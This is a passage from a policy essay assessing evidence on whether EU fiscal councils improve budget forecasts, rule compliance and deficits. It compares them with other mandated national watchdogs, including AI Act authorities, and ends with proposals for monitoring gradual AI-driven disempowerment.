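| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 percentage points | Not significant |
| Optimism about the primary balance | −0.74% of GDP | Not significant |
| Size of errors in forecasts of the primary balance | −1.13% of GDP | Weakly significant |

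Councils made forecasts of the primary balance more accurate, by about two thirds of the average error. This result is only weakly significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in ten. The drop in optimism about the primary balance also became weakly significant when the researchers allowed councils two years to take effect instead of one.

EU law requires independence only for the macroeconomic forecast, where the evidence of improvement is weakest. Budgetary forecasts may have improved more because many institutions publish growth forecasts, so a ministry whose forecast is far from the others already stands out. By contrast, only the government has the detailed figures on revenue and spending, and a council can challenge that monopoly.

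In the same data, stronger fiscal rules were associated with more optimistic forecasts of the primary balance. A government under a strict rule can appear to comply by predicting a good result. The crisis reforms may therefore have increased the temptation to distort budget forecasts while also creating bodies to resist it.

### Better compliance with the rules

The IMF researchers also measured how far each country was from the limits in its national rules. If a rule allows a deficit of 3% of GDP and the deficit is 4%, the gap is −1. Across 35 rules on deficits and spending, they found that the gap was about 1.1% of GDP more favourable where a council existed. Countries missed their deficit rules by an average of 0.9% of GDP, so an effect of this size would close the average gap. They found no such effect for debt rules, which is unsurprising because a country's debt depends largely on past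 deficits and recessions.

The estimate stayed near 1% of GDP when the researchers added political factors, such as how often the government changed, one at a time, but in some of these versions it was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they accounted for budget forecast errors. They read this as a sign that councils improve compliance partly by making budget forecasts more realistic. The compliance measure counts a government that lawfully uses an escape clause as breaking the rule, which may hide part of a council's effect.

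The European Fiscal Board's database records compliance with the four limits of the EU's old Stability and Growth Pact, on the deficit, debt, the structural balance and spending growth. *Do institutional aspects shape the effectiveness of independent fiscal institutions?* (2023) uses it to give each country a yearly score, with one point for every rule it respects. These scores are easy to compare across countries but don't show how far a country was from each limit. A government that cuts its deficit from 6% of GDP to 3.1% gets no point under the deficit rule, while one that goes from 3.1% to 2.9% gets a full point. The study therefore also measures how far spending was from its limit.

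It covers 2000 to 2021 and relates compliance to features of 30 councils, such as whether they meet the minimum standards that their association proposed. The data on these features come from a survey in spring 2022. Many of the councils had changed since they were founded, so the data may not reflect how independent or well staffed they were in earlier years.

The councils have not made compliance with fiscal rules the norm. In *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe deviations from deficit and debt limits since the pandemic as "widespread and persistent", although councils had taken on a larger role. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues also find that countries with stronger rules show more fiscal discipline, but this correlation may arise because disciplined countries are more willing to adopt strong rules. According to the EU IFI Network, net expenditure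 grew faster than planned in 15 of the 27 member states in 2025.

### Lower deficits and debt

Most of the earlier studies found that creating a council was not enough by itself to improve budgets. *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?* (Marcano, Sánchez and Puente, 2024) reviews several of them. Debrun and Kinda studied 58 countries from 1990 to 2011 and found that budget balances were no better in countries that merely had a council, though a council's independence and transparency seemed to help. Maltritz and Wüste looked at 27 EU countries over almost the same years and found that councils helped only in combination with fiscal rules. Nerlich and Reuter found that rules improve the primary balance and that councils strengthen the effect.

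Later European studies are more favourable. Using data from 2000 to 2019, Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean (2020) concluded in *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits* that councils reduce deficits, including during banking crises. Romania's fiscal council published the paper, and Capraru is now one of its members, so it is not a disinterested source. Mkiyes (2023) reported "a strong causal relationship" between councils and better fiscal performance in the EU from 2011 to 2021, especially for councils with legal independence, enough staff and protected budgets. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between countries, but it does not justify the word "causal" because the data begin in the middle of the debt crisis, when many governments were about to cut their deficits whether or not they created a council.

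Marcano and colleagues made the most serious attempt to isolate cause. For each country with a council, they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries without one whose deficits or debt had followed the same course beforehand. They then compared the country with its twin from seven years before the council's creation to five years after it. The data run from 1995 to 2020 and include 13 countries with councils for debt and 15 for the budget balance. Marcano and colleagues estimated each effect in three ways:

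| Effect of a council, in % of GDP | No adjustment | Adjusted for economic and political conditions | Adjusted, with conditions allowed to alter the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt | −4.2 | −1.6 | −6.1 |
| Primary balance | +1.9 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Overall balance | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

Only the first estimate for the primary balance is statistically significant by the usual test. Marcano and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that councils work.

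That conclusion is fair, but it does not show that councils have no effect. All nine estimates are in the favourable direction, although they come from overlapping data and so are not independent confirmations. They are also very imprecise. The first debt estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 20 points to a rise of more than 10. With so few countries, the study could easily miss an effect that finance ministers would consider important.

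The better estimates for the primary balance look suspiciously large. If councils make growth forecasts 0.34 points less optimistic, as the IMF research estimated, and revenue is 45% of GDP, the deficit would fall by about 0.15% of GDP. An improvement of 1.9% of GDP is more than ten times as large. If the council caused it, most of the effect must have come from something other than growth forecasts, such as more honest revenue estimates or public pressure on ministers.

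Other changes in the same years are at least as likely an explanation. By 2020 nearly every EU country had a council, so the synthetic twins had to consist largely of countries outside the EU. Those countries had not signed the Fiscal Compact, and most had not been through the euro crisis. A synthetic Italy can therefore match the real one before its council was set up and still not reflect the other changes that affected Italy afterwards.

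Evidence on borrowing costs has the same weakness. Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean's *Fiscal Rules, Independent Fiscal Institutions, and Sovereign Risk* covers 24 EU states from 2007 to 2019 and finds that insurance against government default cost less in countries with councils. But in 2012 the European Central Bank promised to buy the bonds of euro-area countries in trouble, and default insurance became much cheaper, especially in the weaker economies. Several of those economies were setting up their councils at the time.

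### How selection can imitate an effect

Countries that already care about low debt are more likely to create a strong council, and they would probably have lower deficits than other countries even without one. Imagine two countries where councils have no effect. Country A starts with a deficit of 4% of GDP and Country B with 6%. An economic recovery reduces both by one point. Voters in A have also turned against debt, so its government both cuts spending by 2% of GDP and creates a council, while B does neither. A ends with a deficit of 1% and B with 5%.

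A researcher who wants to know what the council achieved can compare these figures in several ways:

| Comparison | Apparent effect on the deficit | Its real causes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B at the end | 4 points lower | The original difference (2) and A's spending cuts (2) |
| A before and after | 3 points lower | The recovery (1) and A's spending cuts (2) |
| A's improvement and B's | 2 points lower | A's spending cuts (2) |

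The last comparison is the best, and the IMF regressions and the study by Marcano and colleagues both use versions of it. It removes the original difference and the recovery. But its estimate of the council's effect still includes two points that came from the voters' change of mind, because that change happened in only one country and at the same time as the council was created.

A council's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Most euro-area governments adopted a balanced-budget rule and created a council at about the same time, some of them under pressure from bond markets or lenders. A country that sets up a council at the worst point of a crisis will usually have better finances five years later, which can make the council look more effective than it was. But if lenders impose councils on the countries whose finances have the worst prospects, the councils can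 look less effective than they were.

To isolate a council's effect, researchers can look for something that influences whether a country has one but does not otherwise affect its budget. The IMF researchers tried euro membership and the age of the population, among other variables, and found nothing suitable. Euro membership was unsuitable because it brought a common interest rate and stricter supervision of budgets along with the duty to have a council.

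Forecasts allow a better test than deficits because the European Commission forecasts growth for the same countries, and an unexpected recovery should make its figures look too cautious as well. Researchers could compare the gap between each ministry's forecast and the Commission's before and after the country got a council. If ministries had become more cautious only because times were bad, the Commission probably would have too, and the gap would hardly change. This test would address the main doubt about Jankovics and Sherwood's result, that the recovery may explain it, but not the possibility that a government created a council because it had already decided to be more honest.

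### Councils created by law and councils created by choice

A legal duty to create a council could in principle solve the selection problem. If the law obliges Country B to create one too, voters' attitudes to debt no longer determine which countries have councils. Researchers could then compare states that had to create a council with similar states that were free not to.

Too few EU countries went without a council to allow such a comparison. The requirement took effect across the whole euro area almost at once, and most states outside the euro already had a council or soon created one. Only Poland went without one until 2026, and a single country is not enough for a control group.

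Capraru and colleagues' study of deficits comes closest to comparing bound and unbound states. They found that councils were associated with smaller deficits both inside and outside the euro area, which might suggest that the legal duty makes little difference. But the Fiscal Compact also came to bind three of the countries outside the euro, so both groups included councils that existed at least partly because of a European obligation.

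They also found that councils mattered more in countries that had created them before 2013. This fits the idea that home-grown councils work better, but selection or the extra years of practice could also explain it. The year a council was created doesn't reliably show who wanted it, since Ireland's dates from before 2013 but was part of the terms of its rescue loan.

In a 2015 survey reported in *EU Independent Fiscal Institutions*, Horvath (2018) asked the councils to rate their origins from 1 (imposed from outside) to 5 (a local initiative). The average was 2.8, the lowest for any of the survey's eight questions about good practice, and the answers varied widely. Horvath also built an index of each council's potential to scrutinise the budget, based on its tasks, money, staff and access to information, how well the public knew it, and how often government and parliament engaged with it.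 Councils with stronger local roots tended to score higher on the index.

The Dutch, Portuguese and Slovak councils did well in Horvath's rankings, and those of Cyprus, Estonia, Germany and Luxembourg did badly. The Portuguese and Slovak councils reported strong domestic roots even though they dated only from the debt crisis. Evidently, a council can have local support even if it was created while European pressure was growing.

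The index measures what a council is equipped to do, and Horvath thought it too early to study the councils' effect on budgets. The councils themselves supplied most of the information on both sides of the comparison, and one with a good budget and an attentive parliament may be more inclined to describe itself as home-grown. Horvath also warned that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

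The IMF researchers tried to compare the results of home-grown councils with those of councils that governments had created under external pressure, and the results of councils founded before 2007 with those of later ones. The groups were too small for reliable estimates.

No study therefore settles whether councils required by EU law perform as well as those that countries chose to create themselves. The limited evidence tends to favour the latter, but selection would produce the same pattern even if a council's origin made no difference.

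### Persistent deficits and worried councils

The European Court of Auditors remarked that Italy and Spain had stronger national frameworks on paper but had shown no matching improvement. This is a reasonable objection to the expectation that a new law will change budgets on its own, and both countries have relatively strong councils by European standards. But two countries with high debts and difficult politics cannot show what councils do in general, and the remark does not show how large their deficits would have been without councils.

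Because of the pandemic, the EU suspended its normal limits on deficits and debt from 2020 to 2023, when most of the new councils were between five and ten years old. The councils could still judge forecasts, but the EU rules they were supposed to help enforce hardly constrained governments. A council created in 2014 had at most six ordinary years before the suspension, and the rules that followed were different. Data from the suspended years are weak evidence of whether councils improve compliance, but the studies that run to 2020 or 2021 include some of those years.

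In June and July 2026, the EU IFI Network asked 32 institutions in 26 EU countries and the United Kingdom how concerned they were about their government's budget stance, its compliance with EU rules, its compliance with national rules, and its transparency. For the first time in the survey's three years, no council said it was entirely unconcerned about any of these. Councils in 21 of 26 countries were worried about the budget stance, and councils in ten were highly concerned about compliance with EU rules.

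The absence of unconcerned councils is a small change from 2024, when only six of roughly a hundred answers were "not concerned at all". The Network also averages the answers when a country has two councils, so one mildly worried council is enough to remove the other's "not concerned at all". The increase in high concern about EU rules after a calmer 2025 is more informative, as are the councils' views on debt. Councils in nine of 27 countries doubted that debt would be on a downward path by the end of the government's plan, and more than half considered their country's long-term finances unsustainable under current policies.

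Defenders of the councils can reply that the councils should be judged against what would have happened without them. Governments in 2026 were paying for rearmament and an energy shock, and without the councils' checks, deficits might have been larger or forecasts less honest. Worried councils are also doing part of their job. A survey that found councils satisfied in a year of rising deficits would be a worse sign, because it would suggest that they were afraid to criticise or had not noticed.

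The reply is correct, but it could excuse almost any bad result. By the same reasoning, the councils can't automatically be credited with good results, such as the cautious growth forecasts of 2014 to 2016, which might have appeared without any council. Supporters and critics both need a comparison with similar governments that nobody was monitoring, and Europe no longer has any.

In the 2026 survey, councils in nine countries named poor access to data as a major obstacle to their work, up from two in 2024, and councils in six said the same about resources, also up from two. If a study finds that such councils changed little, the reason may be that independent monitoring does not influence governments, or that these governments never allowed enough monitoring to test its effect.

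## Other international duties to create independent national watchdogs

Governments have also created other watchdogs under international duties, some weaker and some stronger than those for fiscal councils. The EU only recommended national productivity boards. Data protection authorities can rely on a court to defend their independence. A UN treaty requires national preventive mechanisms, which inspect prisons and other places of detention. The most recent duties concern authorities that supervise AI systems.

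| Body | Legal force | Deadline | Independence required | Central partner | Enforcement | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal councils | EU law and a treaty | End of 2013 for the first directive | No instructions; functional autonomy is enough | None with authority over them | Commission and Court, but no ruling on a council's independence | All 27 EU states |
| Productivity boards | EU recommendation | March 2018 | Independent analysis | None | None | 18 EU states in 2021 |
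| Data protection authorities | EU law and the EU treaties | October 1998 for the first directive | "Complete independence" | European Data Protection Board | Commission and Court, with rulings against three states | All 27 EU states |
| Preventive mechanisms | UN treaty that states may join | One year after joining | Functional independence and independent staff | UN subcommittee | Advice and public criticism | Most of the more than 90 parties |
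| AI Act authorities | EU regulation | August 2025 | Independent and impartial use of powers | AI Board | Commission and Court | Complete in 9 of 27 EU states in June 2026 |
| Oversight under the AI convention | Treaty not yet in force | None of its own | Independent and impartial work | Conference of the Parties | Reports to the conference | No duty in force yet |

### Productivity boards

The Five Presidents' report of 2015 proposed the European Fiscal Board and, in each euro-area country, a national body to monitor that country's competitiveness. In *Competitiveness boards or wage boards?*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned that the national bodies would focus mainly on wages and might eventually influence pay settlements.

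The Council settled for productivity boards under a recommendation, a type of EU act with no binding force. The Council of the European Union's *Establishment of National Productivity Boards* (2016) gave euro-area states until 20 March 2018 to set them up. Its preamble, as EU Monitor reproduces it, only encouraged the other states to set up similar bodies. The Commission then had a year to report on progress and on whether binding rules seemed necessary, a clause the unions also disliked.

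Ten of the 19 euro-area states had a national productivity board by February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on the implementation of the Council Recommendation* (2019). By July 2021, 18 EU states had one, including some outside the euro. The Commission's *Follow-up of the progress report on the implementation of the Council Recommendation* (2021) found that Austria, Estonia, Italy and Spain still had none, and that Romania had wound its board down. Austria later set one up alongside its Fiscal Advisory Council.

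The request therefore produced a productivity board in about half of the euro area within a year of the deadline and in about four fifths within three and a half years, a good result for a text that carried no penalty. The fiscal duty did better over a similar period. Every euro-area state had a working fiscal council by March 2017, a little over three years after the deadline. The contrast is clearest in Italy and Spain, which both built relatively strong fiscal councils when the law required them but had not created a productivity board by 2021. The debt crisis also put far more pressure on them to create a fiscal council, so the legal duty does not fully explain the difference.

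The recommendation was also easy to satisfy. According to a summary of the European Commission's 2019 report, the boards were supposed to be objective, neutral and independent "regarding analysis and content", which applies more to their work than to the institutions themselves. Portugal, for example, formed its board from research offices in the finance and economy ministries, though those offices could hardly have served as its fiscal council.

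*National Productivity Boards after Seven Years* (García, Leodolter and Turrini) describes the network of boards as well established, but the network has no counterpart to the European Fiscal Board. *Recharging Europe's Competitiveness* (Thomas and Reinstaller, 2026) points out that no EU-level body brings the boards' findings together or gives independent advice based on them, and proposes creating one.

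### What the Court required of data protection authorities

Data protection authorities investigate how companies and public bodies use personal data, decide on complaints and can order changes. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required them to act with "complete independence". The Court of Justice has ruled against Germany, Austria and Hungary for breaching this requirement, each time over a different kind of government influence.

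Germany's federal states supervised the authorities that monitored private companies. The German government argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that in a democracy ministers who answer to parliament must be able to oversee the administration. In March 2010 the Court rejected both arguments. A state government might want to protect a local employer, or use a company's data itself. The risk of interference was enough, even without proof that a minister had ever interfered, because officials might adapt their decisions in advance to what they thought their supervisors wanted.

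The Court's argument about democracy resembles Fasone's defence of fiscal councils. Parliament can still define the authority's powers, appoint its leaders and require reports from it, and courts can review its decisions, without a minister supervising individual cases.

Austrian law forbade anyone to give instructions to the members of the data protection commission. But the official who managed the commission's daily work was a civil servant under a superior in the Federal Chancellery, the Chancellery supplied the staff, and the chancellor could demand information on any aspect of the commission's work. In October 2012 the Court held that freedom from instructions was necessary but not sufficient for independence. An official who depends on a ministry for promotion has a reason to be careful even if nobody gives an order. But the Court did not require a separate budget, as long as the way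 the ministry provided money and staff left the authority independent.

The Hungarian case concerned a data protection commissioner whom parliament had elected in September 2008 for six years. Parliament replaced the office with a new authority from January 2012 and ended the commissioner's term early. In April 2014 the Court decided that Hungary was free to reorganise the institution but had to let the commissioner serve the full term. Otherwise any government could remove an inconvenient watchdog by renaming its office. The decision came less than six months before the original term was due to end and did not put the commissioner back in office.

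The EU later wrote much of this into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Data protection authorities must choose their own staff and have a separate, public annual budget. Members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. These rules cover most of the points that the European Court of Auditors found missing from the law on fiscal councils.

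National data protection authorities have to cooperate on cross-border cases, and the European Data Protection Board can issue guidance and opinions, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Board can also settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions, a power that no European body has over fiscal councils.

The GDPR requires member states to give their data protection authorities adequate resources but sets no minimum, and in 2024 many of these authorities told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that they had too few staff.

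### Why fiscal councils have had no such protection

Hungary treated its first fiscal council much as it treated its data protection commissioner. In early 2009, parliament elected the council's members, led by George Kopits, to nine-year terms. At the end of 2010, after the council had criticised the new government's plans, parliament abolished its office and replaced the members. No European court ruled on these changes, because EU law did not yet require a fiscal council. The 2013 Regulation would not have protected the council either, since Hungary does not use the euro.

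Fiscal councils still lack a comparable defence. The first reason is the wording of Regulation 473/2013, which forbids instructions but accepts functional autonomy inside a larger institution. Austria's data protection commission had roughly that autonomy, and the Court found it insufficient for "complete independence". The fiscal section of Belgium's High Council of Finance would probably fail the same test, because its few officials also work for the finance ministry's research department.

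Data protection authorities also have a firmer legal basis than fiscal councils. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require independent oversight of data protection. Neither mentions fiscal councils, so EU legislators could weaken or remove the duty to have one by amending an ordinary law.

A company that is fined, or a person whose complaint fails, can challenge a data protection authority's decision in court, and national judges can refer questions about the authority to the Court of Justice. A fiscal council's opinion changes nobody's legal rights, so in practice the Commission would have to bring any case, and it also negotiates budgets with the governments it would be suing. So far it has pursued governments mainly over missing national laws on budgetary frameworks, and the Court has never had to define how independent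 a fiscal council must be.

### Inspectors of prisons and other places of detention

The UN adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture in 2002, and it has been in force since 2006. Joining is voluntary, but states that join must have one or more independent national preventive mechanisms within a year, though they can ask for more time. The mechanisms visit prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and other places where people cannot leave freely. They look for conditions that make abuse likely and recommend changes without waiting for a complaint.

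Fairly detailed rules protect their independence. The state must guarantee the functional independence of the mechanism and its staff, and provide the necessary resources. Inspectors choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and can talk to detainees in private. The state may not punish anyone for giving them information. A prison governor who refuses to let inspectors in is clearly breaking these rules, whereas EU law gives a fiscal council only "adequate and timely access" to information, which leaves a ministry more room to decide what is adequate.

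States have organised the work in different ways, as they did with fiscal councils. Many gave it to an existing ombudsman, who handles complaints about public authorities. The United Kingdom divided it among about 20 inspectorates and monitoring bodies.

The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, the mechanisms' international partner, has 25 independent experts. It advises governments on setting up a mechanism, visits places of detention itself and can contact national inspectors directly, in confidence if necessary. It also names states that are long overdue in creating a mechanism. The European Fiscal Board has no comparable mandate to support national councils.

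The subcommittee cannot fine a government, but its criticism sometimes works. Germany entrusted the inspections to a small agency of honorary part-time members. After the subcommittee examined the agency in 2013 and criticised its resources, the German states increased the membership of their commission from four to eight, which is still very few for a country with thousands of places of detention.

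In 2019 Brazil's president issued a decree that removed the national mechanism's members from their paid posts and made the work unpaid. The subcommittee objected, but the inspectors needed a domestic court to enforce the treaty, and Brazil's Supreme Court overturned the changes in 2022.

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes safety and documentation duties on "high-risk" systems used in areas such as recruitment and education. Article 70 requires each member state to have at least a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, data and source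 code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the deadline of 2 August 2025. A week earlier, 13 states had not yet announced which authorities they would use. Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over which office should get the new powers, slow legislation and political events such as Germany's early election. Such disputes hardly arose with fiscal councils, since few ministries seek the power to criticise the budget.

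Governments then caught up slowly. By 17 June 2026, nine states had both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had designated none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), became the country's main market surveillance authority on 29 July.

A country described as having "designated" a watchdog may still lack full supervision. Denmark's AI law had been in force for a year when B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no way for people to complain. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law did not cover all the rules that took effect in August 2026, which include labels on deepfakes.

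#### Independence and staff

*Article 70* of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but some countries have still given these roles to ministers. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, and Ireland chose a minister as its single point of contact until a national AI office could take over.

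The Act is stricter about some high-risk systems used in policing, border control, justice and elections, for which states must use a data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. Governments have otherwise been divided on giving data protection authorities a role. Of the 14 national plans Pinto examined, nine included them as market surveillance authorities and five left them out. Germany's data protection authorities called their exclusion a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". They also quoted a draft law that justified excluding them on the grounds that they focused mainly on protecting those rights.

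Staffing is uneven, and the available figures cover different things:

| Authority or task | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI supervision agency | 55 | Total expected in early 2026 |
| Germany, posts estimated in the bill | 43 | 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts |
| Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, January 2026 | 34.2 | Supervision under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act |
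| EU-level unit that evaluates AI models | 36 | July 2026 |

The Spanish figure comes from *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025), and the German figures come from a bill in the Bundestag and a government answer to the Bundestag. The figure for the EU unit comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

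Germany and Spain differ much less here than in their fiscal councils. Germany is evidently willing to pay for supervision in some fields, so its tiny fiscal board reflects a choice about fiscal monitoring in particular. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that differences in structure and approach, as well as limited capacity, were making consistent enforcement hard.

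Article 70 of the AI Act has one safeguard that the fiscal laws lack. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on how much money and staff their authorities have and whether these are enough. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a group of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. A government may therefore have to defend its figures to other governments, although it still writes the assessment itself.

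#### Fundamental-rights bodies and later amendments

Article 77 lets public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, ask for documents about high-risk systems and request tests. All 27 states had named these bodies by June 2026, a much better record than under Article 70, because governments only had to list existing institutions. The Act itself gave those institutions their extra powers. The lists range from one body in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Hungary listed only its data protection authority, which replaced the commissioner whose early removal the Court condemned.

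In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In Article 70, it changed only a paragraph on advice to companies and kept the requirements on independence, resources and designation. The larger change was to the timetable. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028. This gave the late states more time before their authorities face the most demanding work, so their lateness harmed them less than it might have.

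The Commission has warned that it may open infringement procedures against states without a market surveillance authority. In spring 2026, its list of national contact points had only eight entries, and three of those still needed a final national decision.

#### Products and rights

None of these bodies measures how much influence people keep over society. Suppose every bank in a country used lawful AI systems to decide who gets a loan. The authorities would check whether each system met the rules, including those on human oversight, and a rights body might investigate discrimination. But nobody would be responsible for recording that bank employees no longer made most lending decisions, or for assessing what this meant for the economy.

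The Act does mention a loss of human control. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must address that risk, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them centrally. Because this duty concerns what a particular model might do, decisions could gradually shift to thousands of systems, all working as intended, without any breach for the AI Office to find.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

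The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the convention. These mechanisms must work independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. The article does not require a new institution and sets no rules on appointments, dismissal or budgets, so it is closer to the 2011 fiscal directive than to the GDPR.

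The convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, three of them member states of the Council of Europe. Even if four more parties had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

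Ratification may also change little inside the EU, which has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. Parties outside the EU have more freedom, since they can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

### How much the legal form matters

Governments did not act faster under a binding deadline. About eleven months after the respective deadlines, ten of 19 euro-area states had voluntarily created a productivity board, while only nine of 27 EU states had both of the AI authorities that a regulation required. An AI authority is harder to set up because it needs a law that allows it to fine companies, whereas a productivity board needs little more than economists. The comparison suggests that the difficulty of the task affects speed at least as much as the legal force of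 the duty.

A binding duty seems to matter more for reluctant governments. Poland had no fiscal council until the 2024 directive obliged it to create one. A binding duty also makes it harder for a government to close a body, as Romania could do with its productivity board because it had no such duty to keep one.

Precise standards give a watchdog something specific to invoke, such as a prison inspector's right to a private interview, and they are easy to copy. When finance ministers agreed the rules for fiscal councils in 2024, they left out the GDPR's protections on terms, dismissal and staffing, which had been in use for six years, perhaps because they considered such rules excessive for a body that only gives advice. The argument for protecting members from dismissal is at least as strong for fiscal councils as for data protection authorities, because a body without formal powers depends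 even more on its freedom to criticise.

A court can make a vague standard precise, as the Court of Justice did with the words "complete independence". Litigation works best against visible acts, such as a dismissal or a law allowing supervision of the watchdog. Slow underfunding is much harder to challenge. The Court also can't act until somebody brings a case, and its ruling may come too late for the person it was meant to protect.

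The Commission could now bring a case over the resources of a euro-area fiscal council, because Regulation 473/2013 already requires them to be adequate. Belgium has still largely not applied its 2018 decree on its council's staff and funding. A case against Belgium would test whether a court can enforce the "adequate resources" requirement.

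## Whether a similar duty could create national monitors of AI-driven disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over work that institutions now need people to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. It argues that the gradual loss could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending the result.

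The hypothesis depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Elections and consumer choice also play a part, but Kulveit and colleagues stress that companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that accepts their rule. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most jobs, companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, the state will rely increasingly on taxes from AI profits, so it will have less to lose if its citizens are badly educated or go on strike. The companies that gain can spend their money on lobbying and shaping opinion, which makes the change harder to undo.

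Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping AI-driven disempowerment. It may also be hard to notice, since each step is small. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could give up authority to AI systems before anyone notices, and suggests repeated measurements to catch the decline early. A national monitor would apply that idea to a whole country.

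### Doubts about the hypothesis

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own the capital and receive the profits. These owners could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with almost all the power. The essay's rough guess is that a world in which AI systems do what people want but everybody still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

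Duvenaud replies that ownership has protected people badly in the past. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of the argument and that people might keep a small share of the income forever. Most people lose influence whichever side is right, so a monitor would not have to settle the dispute. But it would have to measure the influence of ordinary citizens, because a count of everything that "humans" own or decide would look healthy even if a hundred people held all of it.

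The same essay also argues that handing decisions to a well-designed AI system could be good for people, which is a reason not to treat every automated decision as a loss. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it appears. That supports a monitor more than it undermines one, because governments can respond in time only if somebody is measuring the problem.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios describe societies sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects such resistance to slow or redirect the process, and to take different courses in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. This is a good objection to the prediction of a smooth global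 decline, and also a reason to have national monitors, which could record those differences and give people facts to organise around.

The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions follow people's interests as well as the argument assumes. If they don't, a monitor that uses the present as its benchmark would defend a level of influence that many citizens never had.

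### Proposals to measure or monitor it

Researchers have started to develop measures of disempowerment. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, April 2026) found no widely accepted metrics, proposed three, and recommended that governments track them over time. Duvenaud mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and a small public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects indicators from the economy and culture.

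Others have proposed new institutions with different jobs. The closest to a fiscal council is the "Office for Superintelligence", which the British think tank Policy Exchange proposed in June 2025 in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025). According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it would work like the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, advising public bodies and auditing how well the government has prepared for AI. This is a national proposal about the state's readiness for AI, and citizens could still lose influence over a government that is ready.

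The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on 16 November 2026. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists its recommendations, which include an independent capacity to evaluate AI models. Four days earlier, the European Parliament had voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that opposed purely automated political decisions and called for an "AI observatory" at the Parliament and an international agreement, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reported. Proposals for AI treaties mostly concern the development of dangerous models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews them, recommends strict oversight of developers above a computing-power threshold, with audits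 under a network of national AI safety institutes.

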